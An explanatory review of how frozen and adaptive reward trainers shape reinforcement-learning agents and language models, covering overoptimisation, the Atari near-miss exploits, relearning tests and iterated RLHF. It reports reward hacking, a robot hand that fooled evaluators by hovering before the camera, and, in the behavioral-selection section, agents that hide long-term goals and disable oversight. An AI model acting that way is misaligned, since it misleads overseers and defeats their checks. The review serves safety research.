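# How a learner's values differ when its trainer is frozen and when its trainer keeps adapting

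## Frozen, adaptive and strategic trainers

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its actions. An algorithm uses these scores, called rewards, to adjust the system so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Developers first used the method mostly for games and control problems, and it is now a standard stage in building chatbots. The learner, or policy, is the system being trained. Its behaviour at any moment is a probability distribution over actions or, for a language model, over replies. The trainer is whatever supplies the reward, which can be a person, a written rule, a second model, an opponent, or a mix of these.

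A frozen trainer keeps the same scoring rule throughout the learner's training. An adaptive trainer changes its scores, labels or tasks in response to the learner's current behaviour. The difference matters because reward training pushes a learner towards whatever the reward favours, even when the reward is mistaken, and an adaptive trainer has a chance of catching a mistake while it is still growing. The values, or goals, that the learner ends up with are the things its behaviour consistently promotes, including in situations unlike its training.

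### How reward shapes behaviour

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training of language models, boils the usual algorithms down to one line:

change in parameters ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(action | situation)

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. The right-hand factor is the direction to change them in to make that action more likely. Ψ is a single number for how well the action turned out, often the reward minus the average reward for that situation. The update makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. For a language model, the action is usually a whole reply, which gets a single score.

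That line doesn't include the true reward, which is the quality the developers want. The learner trains on a proxy reward, the score it actually receives, and the developers hope that this proxy tracks the true reward. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define the "proxy gap" for each reply as its true reward minus its proxy reward. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while the true reward stays the same or falls.

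### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. What developers can collect is comparisons: they show a person two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a model that gives any reply a numerical score, to agree with those choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

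P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that the judge prefers A depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score doesn't change it. The probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent when A leads by one point, 88 percent by two, and over 99 percent by five.

To fit the reward model, developers compute the loss −log P for the chosen reply in each recorded comparison. If the chosen reply leads by one point, the loss is about 0.31. If it trails by two points, the loss is about 2.13, and the fitting procedure adjusts the scores much more strongly in its favor. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established this approach, annotators ranked between four and nine replies per prompt, and Lambert puts the reward model's training set at 33,000 prompts.

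The formula assumes that each reply has one underlying strength. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits their preferences. The more serious problem here is that the scores are only as reliable as the comparisons behind them. The score for a kind of reply that hardly occurred in the data is an extrapolation.

### The objective and its penalty

Developers know this, so they seldom tell the learner to maximise the score and leave it there. The standard objective is

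maximise: average r(reply) − β × KL(learner ‖ reference)

The reference is normally a copy of the learner from before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the learner has moved from it. It is the logarithm of the ratio between each reply's probability now and its probability under the reference, averaged over the replies the learner now gives. The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It keeps the learner near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the learner from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

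This objective has an exact solution. The best possible learner gives each reply with probability

π*(reply) = π_ref(reply) × exp(r(reply)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference probability and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. So a reply's share depends on how common it was to begin with and, exponentially, on its score. Halving β squares the exponential factor. For a real language model Z is a sum over every possible reply, which is far too expensive to compute, and training only approaches the solution by sampling. With three replies a pocket calculator will do.

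### Three replies

Suppose a learner can answer a question in three ways. Reply 1 is mediocre, Reply 2 is good, and Reply 3 is polished but wrong. The reward model scores the first two correctly. Its training data contained hardly anything like Reply 3, and it gives that reply a 9 when the true quality is 2.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
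| True quality | 4 | 7 | 2 | | |
| Proxy score | 4 | 7 | 9 | | |
| Reference shares | 50% | 49% | 1% | 5.52 | 5.45 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 4.2% | 83.2% | 12.5% | 7.12 | 6.25 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.1% | 47.2% | 52.6% | 8.05 | 4.36 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | under 0.1% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 8.97 | 2.08 |
| β = 0.25, Reply 3 rescored at 2 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 7.00 | 7.00 |

Lowering β here represents training harder against the same reward model. The proxy reward rises down the table until the correction in the last row. The true reward also rises at first, because the learner moves mostly from the mediocre reply to the good one, and it peaks at about 6.35 when β is near 1.35. As β falls further, the proxy reward keeps rising but the true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. By β = 0.25, the proxy reward is at its highest so far, but the learner is much worse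 than it was before training.

Whether the KL penalty keeps the learner from moving to Reply 3 depends on β. Reply 3 leads Reply 2 by two points, but because it was so rare, moving all the way to it incurs a larger penalty than moving all the way to Reply 2. The difference is β × ln(49), or about 3.9β. At β = 1 this extra penalty outweighs the lead. At β = 0.5 the two nearly cancel, which is why the table shows a near-even split. At β = 0.25 the extra penalty is less than one point and Reply 3 wins easily. The penalty delays the exploit, but it applies to real improvement in the same way. When Reply 3 is scored correctly, the learner reaches only 6.85 at β = 1, compared with 7.00 at β = 0.25. Wang and colleagues make the general point that KL measures the size of a shift but not its direction.

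The last row of the table applies only if somebody notices that Reply 3 is bad. Whether that can happen during training depends on the trainer.

### From fixed rules to strategic trainers

The simplest trainer is a fixed scoring rule, such as a frozen reward model or a video game's score counter. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard cautionary example, a learner trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The learner found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared, while crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the race. Only the learner updated, and the score counter received no new information about the intended goal.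 The article covers behaviour only in the training game.

A more adaptive trainer uses a fixed judge to label the learner's current outputs. The judge may be a language model with written instructions for comparing two replies. When a model supplies the judgements in place of a person, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The judge's standard stays frozen, but the outputs it labels change with the learner, so the trainer as a whole counts as adaptive. The judge labels replies that were too rare to appear in an old dataset once the learner starts producing them. If it is wrong about such replies, it repeats the error each time it labels them.

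Developers can also retrain the reward model in rounds. They train the learner for a while, collect comparisons of its new replies, refit the reward model and repeat. Between refits the trainer is frozen and the learner can overoptimise against it, and longer rounds give it more time to do so. Updating the reward model at every step removes these frozen periods, but the same reply can then earn different scores an hour apart, and the learner and the reward model each have to learn while the other is changing.

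An adversary adapts with an aim opposed to the learner's. For example, it might search for prompts that make a chatbot misbehave while the chatbot trains to resist them. In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that a learner trained to beat one predefined opponent has no guarantee against a stronger one, and that methods that train both sides together try to provide that guarantee. An adversary is good at finding hard cases, but a judge still has to decide what counts as failing them, and that judge may be frozen.

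The trainers described so far react to what the learner does now. A strategic trainer chooses its signal by predicting how the learner will change in response, like the leader in a leader-follower game in game theory. In the example with three replies, honest scores of 4, 7 and 2 and a β of 1 lead the learner to give the good reply 95 percent of the time. A trainer that knows the formula could score the mediocre reply at 0 instead of 4, which would raise the good reply's share to 99.9 percent. The 0 misstates the mediocre reply's quality but trains the learner more effectively. A trainer that is mistaken about which reply is good could use the same method just as effectively to promote the wrong one.

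### Adaptation and new information

Adaptive trainers tend to do better than frozen ones because they usually also receive new information, which has little to do with adapting itself. When developers retrain a reward model in rounds, they pay people for more comparisons, while the frozen reward model it is tested against gets none. An improvement could then come from having more comparisons, from having comparisons of the learner's current behaviour, or from both.

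The three-reply case separates the effect of adaptation from the effect of new information. Suppose the developers refit the reward model repeatedly, but the judge behind the comparisons shares its error and prefers Reply 3 to Reply 2 in 88 percent of cases. Each refit reproduces Reply 3's two-point lead, and at β = 0.25 the learner still ends up at 2.08 because the refits add no new information. If someone instead corrects the score of Reply 3 before training begins and the reward model then stays frozen, the learner reaches 7.00 without any adaptation.

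Adapting does make new information easier to get, however. If developers draw pairs of replies from the reference model, only about 2 percent of the pairs compare Reply 3 with a different reply. Once the learner has drifted to the β = 0.5 optimum, half of the pairs drawn from it do, so much of a small labelling budget goes toward the mistake that is causing the damage. If the developers wait until β = 0.25, the figure drops back to about 3 percent, because nearly every pair compares Reply 3 with itself.

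A fair test would therefore give both trainers the same number of labels from the same judge, and vary only whether the labelled replies come from the current learner or the initial one. Without outside information, adaptive trainers, unlike frozen ones, also risk coadaptation. The learner and trainer become fitted to each other, so their agreement is no longer evidence that either is right. Wang and colleagues warn that this loop can settle on shared shortcuts, and they consider outside preference data or a real adversary necessary to prevent it.

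### What good behaviour in training leaves open

Suppose the correction has worked and the learner gives the good reply nearly every time. One learner might do so because its behaviour promotes correct answers, and another because its behaviour promotes high marks from whatever is grading it. On this prompt, they give identical replies and earn the same reward.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a reward model's score. Training strengthens any pattern inside the agent that leads to rewarded actions, whatever its goal, and agents with quite different motives would get the maximum reward. The agent might aim at reward itself. It might have some unrelated long-term goal and seek high reward to keep its influence through training. Or it might have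 a collection of narrow habits, such as hard-coding test cases and flattering the user, an example from the follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. An agent that wanted only to pass the correct tests would score lower, because passing the faulty tests is also rewarded.

After training, the agent with the long-term goal has reason to disable oversight when it can, while the patchwork of habits probably does not generalise to anything so novel. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a learner keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one. A study of trainers therefore has to report whether it measured behaviour in training or goals outside it, as well as who updates and what new information arrives. The essay suggests testing an agent's goals by credibly offering it a high reward for something harmful. An agent that seeks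 reward will accept, while one that seeks lasting influence will decline so that its goal stays hidden.

All this is argument, and the follow-up concedes that it omits the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motives, which might turn out to be their main cause. The essay also uses "motive" loosely, to model how inputs lead to outputs, without claiming that the network contains any part that corresponds to a goal. Some researchers do look for such parts, while *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On that view, the values belong to the character, and much of their content was there before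 any reward was given. We can compare two trainers without choosing between these accounts, by putting both learners into the same unfamiliar situations and seeing what each one's behaviour promotes.

According to the selection essay, if developers only ever use a handful of reward functions, such as a fixed reward model plus some test cases, a learner with a separate habit for each can score perfectly. Every new environment in which those habits fail strengthens more general motives. The essay does not extend this argument to adaptive trainers, but the extension implies that a trainer that keeps changing what it rewards will gradually eliminate narrow habits. It does not settle whether the intended goal replaces them or a general tendency to work out what the grader currently rewards. Either could raise the training score.

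## Atari agents trained with live and with frozen human feedback

Researchers first compared live and frozen feedback on video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train learners on goals that a person can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula, such as a good backflip. They tested their method mainly on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks. These tasks already had a score, which the researchers hid from the learner and used as the true reward when checking the results. The networks were tiny by current standards. Later sections cover more recent work, beginning with language models whose developers retrain the reward model in rounds.

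The method runs three processes at once. The learner plays and trains on the reward model's scores. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of the learner's play and picks the clip in which better things happen. The reward model trains to agree with those choices. It scores every moment of play separately, adds up the scores over each clip, and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals.

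An Atari run with human feedback used 5,500 comparisons, each of which took three to five seconds. In many of the experiments, a program replaced the person and always preferred the clip with the higher game score. These synthetic labels let the researchers study the method without labeling errors.

### Pong with labels from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. In one version, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, when the learner still played at random. With minor exceptions, each Atari run still used 5,500 labels and each robotics run 700, all synthetic. This comes close to the fair test of adaptation described earlier, because this version differed from the full method mainly in which stage of the learner's play the labels covered.

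The version with only early labels performed poorly. In Pong, where each player tries to knock a ball past the other's paddle, the early labels sometimes produced a learner that avoided losing points but didn't score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. The researchers' explanation is that the learner reaches different situations as it improves, so a reward model fitted to its early play captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point, so its clips presumably gave the reward model many examples of losing points and very few of winning them.

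In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's account of the project, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) add that without new feedback, a reward model has to extrapolate to unfamiliar situations and can overestimate their value. In their Pong example, the learner came to value a continuing rally more than either winning or losing the point.

In the frozen version, the trainer received no more information about the goal after the early labels, and only the learner kept changing. In the standard version, both kept updating, and the trainer continued to receive labels of the learner's newer play, though less and less often. The researchers measured behaviour only in the tasks the learners had trained on. They concluded that people need to give feedback during reinforcement learning, not just before it.

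That conclusion is slightly broader than the experiment supports. Random play is about the least informative data for fitting a frozen reward model for Pong. Perhaps freezing would be harmless once the reward model had also seen good play.

### The joint protocol in nine games

Much of the same group tested that possibility a year later. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used nine games: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They included Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because a learner that explores them without help gets almost nowhere. To provide that help, they added recordings of an expert human player to the comparisons. Training went as follows:

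1. The learner trains to imitate the expert's recorded games.
2. The learner plays, and the program picks random pairs of 1.7-second clips from its play. The annotator, who is either a person or the synthetic judge, labels 500 pairs.
3. The reward model trains on these labels. In some versions the program adds 1,000 automatic labels, each preferring a clip of the expert to a clip of the learner.
4. The learner trains on the expert's games again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
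5. The learner plays for 100,000 steps and trains on the reward model's scores. The reward model doesn't change during this time.
6. The annotator labels new pairs of clips from that play, and the reward model trains on all the labels collected so far.
7. Steps 5 and 6 repeat until the learner has completed 500 rounds, or 50 million steps.

On the fullest schedule, the annotator gave 6,800 labels, including the initial 500. The rate fell from roughly 50 labels per round at the start of training to roughly five at the end, as calculated from the schedule's formula.

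"Live" feedback therefore meant many short frozen periods. With synthetic labels, each period lasted one round. Human annotators labelled clips about every six hours, or every 12 rounds, so a learner could exploit a new loophole for more than a million steps before anyone saw it. The learner trained on batches from a store of up to a million past steps, and the program recalculated the rewards for each batch using the current reward model. When new labels lowered the reward for an exploit, they also lowered it for stored examples of that exploit.

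### Freezing a fully trained reward model

To test the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues froze the one from the best run in each game and trained a new learner on it from scratch. Each frozen reward model had already learned from a full run's worth of labels, including labels of successful play. If a frozen reward model lacks only examples of good behaviour, the new learner should have had an easier time than the original, which started with a barely trained reward model.

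The learner trained with frozen feedback never did significantly better than the one trained with live feedback, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward rose dramatically during training as the real game score collapsed. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list kept by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, describes what the reward model rewarded in each game. In Hero, it rewarded shots that looked as if they would hit a spider but barely missed. In Montezuma's Revenge, it gave the reward too early, for a movement that seemed to lead to grabbing a key but didn't. In Private Eye, it rewarded actions that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect.

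All three exploits are near misses, which is partly explained by how the reward model learns. Comparisons between clips constrain a clip's total reward, but only loosely constrain when in the clip the reward comes. Suppose the reward model places the reward for the key three steps early, which is a fifth of a second. Of the 28 possible 25-step clips that include the wrong moment, the right one or both, 22 include both, so their totals are still correct. The error does no harm while the learner always goes on to take the key, but a new learner can stop just short of it and collect the reward anyway. Ibarz and colleagues likewise attribute the loopholes to the reward model's imprecise timing. They also note that games with few scoring events produce many ties, from which a reward model learns less.

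Live training could close such loopholes because a learner that exploits them fills its clips with near misses. The annotator then prefers other clips, and the reward model stops rewarding the near misses. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to fool it. During live training, they saw temporary episodes in which the game score fell while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. But they found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen.

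The published comparison is good evidence that live labels can correct an exploit, but it uses a single frozen reward model per game, and the collapse appeared in three of the nine games. Most of the live runs also used the synthetic judge, which had access to the game score, so they test how quickly perfect information can repair a reward model.

### When the live judge is wrong

Human annotators were less reliable. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized the learner for dying, which the game's score doesn't do, and the learner became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learner could sometimes gain by dropping the ball on purpose to get an easy hit after the restart. In these games both sides updated and feedback kept arriving, but the feedback rewarded a goal slightly different from the game's score, and more of it would have taught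 that goal more accurately. Ibarz and colleagues had only one run per setting with human labels, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

A live judge can also be deceived by what it sees. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked on screen like a successful grasp. This happened even though the evaluators were giving feedback throughout training. The researchers fixed it by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

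In Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player has to surface for air, the learner never learned to surface in any version of the experiment, even with a perfect judge. Each comparison records only which clip is better, so 10 points against 11 gets the same label as 10 against 100. The labels therefore didn't capture how much more valuable it is to bring divers to the surface than to keep shooting enemies. The extra shooting time the learner gained by staying under also outweighed the small penalty for a lost game. With live labels it scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for a similar learner trained directly on the game score. That direct training supplied far more reward information, as Ibarz and colleagues point out, so the gap can't be attributed to the failure to surface alone.

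### Relearning tests in HalfCheetah

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted a whole study, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, to the kind of frozen-reward experiment that took up about half a page in Ibarz and colleagues' paper. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues call the original learner, whose play supplies the clips, the sampler. After the sampler finishes training, they freeze the reward model and use it to train a new, randomly initialised learner, the relearner. In a relearning test, they compare the true reward that the two learners earn.

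Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running forward, minus a penalty for effort. Each reward model learned from 2,000 synthetic comparisons, spread evenly over 50 rounds. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds. A total budget of 1 million steps allowed 20,000 steps per round, and a budget of 8 million allowed 160,000. For each budget, they trained ten samplers, each with its own reward model, and then five relearners on each frozen reward model, for a total of 50 relearning runs.

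Samplers with more training between rounds performed better, even though longer frozen periods generally give a learner more time to overoptimise. But relearners trained on those samplers' reward models performed worse. The reward models had suffered in a way that the samplers' performance alone did not reveal.

McKinney and colleagues looked for an explanation in the labelled clips. In an example from the 8-million-step budget, nearly all the clips showed the robot earning a high true reward. An example from the 1-million-step budget covered poor, middling and good running much more evenly. A sampler that trains for longer between rounds improves quickly, so few of its clips show poor running. But a relearner starts out running poorly and has to learn to run well using a reward model with little data on anything but good running. This reward model may therefore have failed for lack of examples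 of bad running, unlike the Pong reward model, which failed for lack of examples of good play.

The researchers present this as a hypothesis. They didn't, for example, add clips of poor running to the data for an 8-million-step run to see whether the relearners recovered. In a small grid world, where the learner only had to reach one corner, training the sampler for longer didn't noticeably harm the relearners. The grid may be too simple to show the effect, because a sampler there tends either to find the best route or to fail completely.

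If coverage is the problem, discarding old labels should make it worse. Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a 5,500-label run the reward model was no longer training on any clips of random play. *FLoRA* (2025), a study of simulated robots, addresses a related problem, where adapting a reward model to new preferences makes it forget earlier ones. But Ibarz and colleagues kept every label, and their new learners still found loopholes.

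### What an ensemble can repair

McKinney and colleagues had more success with an ensemble, in which the trainer averages the scores of several reward models. They tested it in a grid world with an inside room and an outside room, where the learner earns reward for staying inside. The samplers spent most of their time inside, so the reward models had little data on the outside room and sometimes gave its squares very high scores by accident.

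With a single reward model, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With an ensemble of five, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same either way. Individual reward models make different accidental errors, so averaging reduces them. If the five errors at a given square were independent, averaging would cut their typical size by more than half, which would often be enough to keep a false peak below the real reward inside.

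The same remedy might not work for the Atari exploits. Averaging removes errors that the reward models don't share, but the near misses seem to come from the short clips that every model in an ensemble would train on. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble used in 2017 because it slowed training and didn't improve the choice of clips. They didn't test whether it would protect a new learner.

### Preventing exploits or steering one learner

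One reading of these experiments is that live feedback prevents reward hacking. When the learner exploits a loophole, the judge sees it and the next labels close it. The Atari results fit this reading well as long as the judge can see the exploit and knows that it's bad. Feedback on behaviour is also purely reactive, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out, so preventing an unacceptable action requires a reward model that is already accurate about things the learner has never done. An Atari learner can miss a thousand spiders without doing any harm, but some mistakes outside a simulator are too harmful to make even once.

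The other reading is that live feedback steers one learner towards good behaviour without producing a reward that specifies the goal. Each batch of labels corrects what that learner is doing at the time. The final reward model can still be seriously wrong about behaviour that the learner has abandoned or never tried, and a new learner may quickly run into these errors. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method with this weakness should count, at most, as training a policy from preferences, not as learning a reward function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* similarly suggests, from theory, that learned rewards are perhaps best seen as aids to training a policy rather than as specifications to optimise.

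This conflicts with the original hopes for the method. Christiano and colleagues say in the abstract of their 2017 paper that the method separates learning the goal from learning the behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* goes further and argues that if we understand the reward function, "we know what the agent is optimizing for". The HalfCheetah samplers are a counterexample to that inference. They ran well, but their reward models couldn't reliably train other agents to run, so nobody could have inferred the samplers' good behaviour from the final reward.

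Checking the reward model against the play of the learner that supplied its training data wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues found that a reward model trained on synthetic labels tracked the game score during that learner's play, where it had the most relevant data. A new learner trained on a frozen reward model for the same game still discovered the loophole with the key.

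The two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports a modest version of each. Live labels kept the original Atari learners from getting stuck in an exploit, and the reward models trained alongside those learners were sometimes unsafe to reuse. The second fact matters a great deal to a developer who wants to train a larger learner on the same reward model, but it may not matter to one who keeps the trained learner and discards the reward model. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) develops a way to learn a reward function from preferences without first collecting an agent's experience in the environment, so that the reward function does not depend on one learner's history.

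Relearning tests also don't show what the original learner values, because they train a new learner on the old task. Testing the original learner's values would require putting it in a new situation, which none of these studies' frozen-reward comparisons did. The comparisons also don't show what happens if the labels stop late in training and the same learner continues training. The early-label Pong experiment kept the same learner, but its reward model was trained only on labels of random play. The later experiments used reward models trained on a full set of labels, but they replaced the learner. Continuing to train the original learner on its own final reward model would show whether live feedback had given it a lasting preference for the intended behaviour, or whether it behaved well only because someone kept correcting it.

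## Language models whose reward model is retrained in rounds

The Atari researchers could check a reward model against the game's own score. Chatbots have no such score, so it was hard to tell how long a language model could train on a frozen reward model before its replies got worse. Few developers now rely on a single frozen reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes preference data and reward models as things developers keep updating. Finding out whether these updates prevent overoptimisation or only postpone it requires some measure of the true reward.

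### How far a learner can push a frozen reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of people to measure the true reward. This "gold" model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. It compared pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its choices. They then trained a learner on one of the small reward models and tracked its gold score. They updated only the learner at this stage, so the small reward model got no further information from the gold model. The test prompts were of the same general kind as the training prompts.

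The gold score rose and then fell, as in the example with three replies. The researchers measured how far the learner had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score fitted the formula

R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The constant a sets how fast the gold score climbs, and b sets how strongly further movement eats into the gain. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller b, while a hardly changed.

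They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the learner's parameters stay fixed, the learner writes n replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. That curve has a different shape, with its own constants:

R(d) = d × (a − b d)

This second formula was chosen using results for up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, a learner that reaches about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak loses everything it gained. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given distance and had an effect like stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. A larger learner didn't help much either. A 6-billion-parameter learner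 started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the overoptimization curve in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the learner directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

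Gao and colleagues also worked out what retraining ought to achieve. Suppose the learner covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. Every stage contributes (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)), and the stages add up to

R = d × (a − b log d + b log k)

Retraining therefore adds b × d × log k. The formula also puts the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high, so a fourth round would add as much to the peak's height as the first. This very optimistic prediction assumes that the distances add up, and that each new reward model is as reliable about the current learner's replies as the first was about the original learner's. The researchers said that both assumptions needed testing.

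### Fresh comparisons from people

Researchers at Anthropic had already tried retraining with human judges. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their reward models were poorly calibrated at high scores, and were worse at predicting which of two replies people would choose when both scored well. They also split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the reward models to train learners. The two reward models agreed early in training, but later the one not used for training gave the learners' replies lower scores than the other did.

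"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (Bai et al., 2022) describes retraining a reward model over several rounds. The researchers suspected that their data contained too few excellent replies. In each round, they had crowdworkers compare replies from their best learner, added these comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on the combined data, and used it to train a new learner. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of a learner's replies, which would make the new comparisons less varied, so they collected replies from several versions of the learner at once.

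A controlled experiment tested whether the new comparisons were better or just more numerous. The researchers trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the early dataset. They trained another on the same number, split evenly among that dataset, comparisons of replies chosen by best-of-n sampling, and comparisons of replies from learners in the later rounds. They then used each reward model to train a 52-billion-parameter learner, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the learner trained with the mixed data.

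This comes close to the fair test described earlier, except that both learners trained on frozen reward models. The advantage came from the labels produced in earlier rounds, and a new learner could gain it without its reward model adapting during training. The experiment covered only helpfulness, and crowdworkers judged it in conversations much like those in training. In the main runs, the learners improved, but the crowdworkers' ratings still didn't match what the reward models predicted.

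New labels also can't supply information that the annotators were never asked for. To collect data on harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers pick the *more* harmful of two replies. These choices showed the reward model what to avoid but very little about what a thoughtful answer to a harmful request looks like. Many early learners recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Another round of the same question would probably have changed little. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of prompts about helpfulness, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best reply in future.

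### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared different ways of running the rounds. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold model in place of people, so they could measure the true reward throughout. Their learner had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of 52,000 instructions. Before the first round, the researchers trained the learner to imitate example answers, which produced the base model. Each round then went as follows:

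1. The latest learner writes two replies to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model picks the better reply in each pair.
3. The researchers choose which labels to use. They can take the newest 1,000, pool the labels from all rounds, or draw a sample from all rounds that is no larger than one round's set. They train a new reward model on the result.
4. They choose how to score replies. They can use the new reward model alone, combine its scores with those of the earlier ones, or average the parameters of all the reward models into one network.
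5. They choose where the learner starts. It can continue from the previous round, go back to the base model, or start from a blend of the previous round's initial and final parameters.
6. The learner trains for 6,000 steps on a scoring rule that doesn't change during the round.

The researchers ran four rounds of each version, with eight random seeds for most versions. The trainer and the learner updated in turns, and the trainer received 1,000 new gold judgements each round. Every 300 steps, they tested the learner on 2,000 unseen instructions. These came from the same dataset, so the study measured how well the trained behaviour carried over to similar prompts, not the learner's goals in a new kind of situation.

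In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence from the base model passed about 200 nats (natural-log units). Over a reply of 256 tokens (pieces of words), the longest the researchers allowed, that divergence is large enough to make an average token about twice as likely as under the base model. By the fourth round, learners that restarted from the base model kept a positive gold score even at these distances.

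The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round but never closed, and for most versions the gains flattened after about three rounds. When the researchers compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, they found a problem that the average scores had partly hidden: the two distributions separated again at high divergence in every round. Overoptimisation became milder and started later, but it did not disappear.

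### Which labels to keep

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. It also gave the reward model more data, with 4,000 labels by the fourth round instead of 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size they tested did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. That threshold may not apply to different models and data, but a reward model trained on 1,000 labels could easily have too little data. The study didn't include a group whose reward model trained on 4,000 labels of the base model's replies, which was needed to separate the effect of more data from the effect of using labels from several rounds.

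The other two versions keep the number of labels constant. In one, the reward model used only the newest labels, so it had as many in round four as in round one. The labels came from the same gold model, and the learner restarted from the same base model. The gold score still held up much better in round four, which suggests that it helps to label the replies of a learner that has already trained on a reward model. This version had only four seeds, but the other, which sampled labels from all rounds, gave a similar result with eight. The comparison isn't perfectly equal, because the earlier labels had shaped the learner that wrote the round-four replies.

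Combining reward models helped less than pooling. When the reward models had 70 million parameters each, averaging their scores worked no better than using the newest model alone. When they had 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round. Averaging had worked better in McKinney and colleagues' grid world, where the reward models made different accidental errors about the same squares. In AlpacaFarm, each reward model had trained on a different learner's replies, so an older one could add outdated judgements to the average.

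### Where the learner restarts

Restarting from the base model in each round was the most reliable choice, although it discards all the learner's previous training. Learners that continued from the previous round did much worse. They overoptimised in each of the first two rounds, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Learners that restarted from the base model, with labels sampled in the same way, improved in every round. Blending the parameters gave steady improvement on average but did not recover the runs that had overoptimised most strongly.

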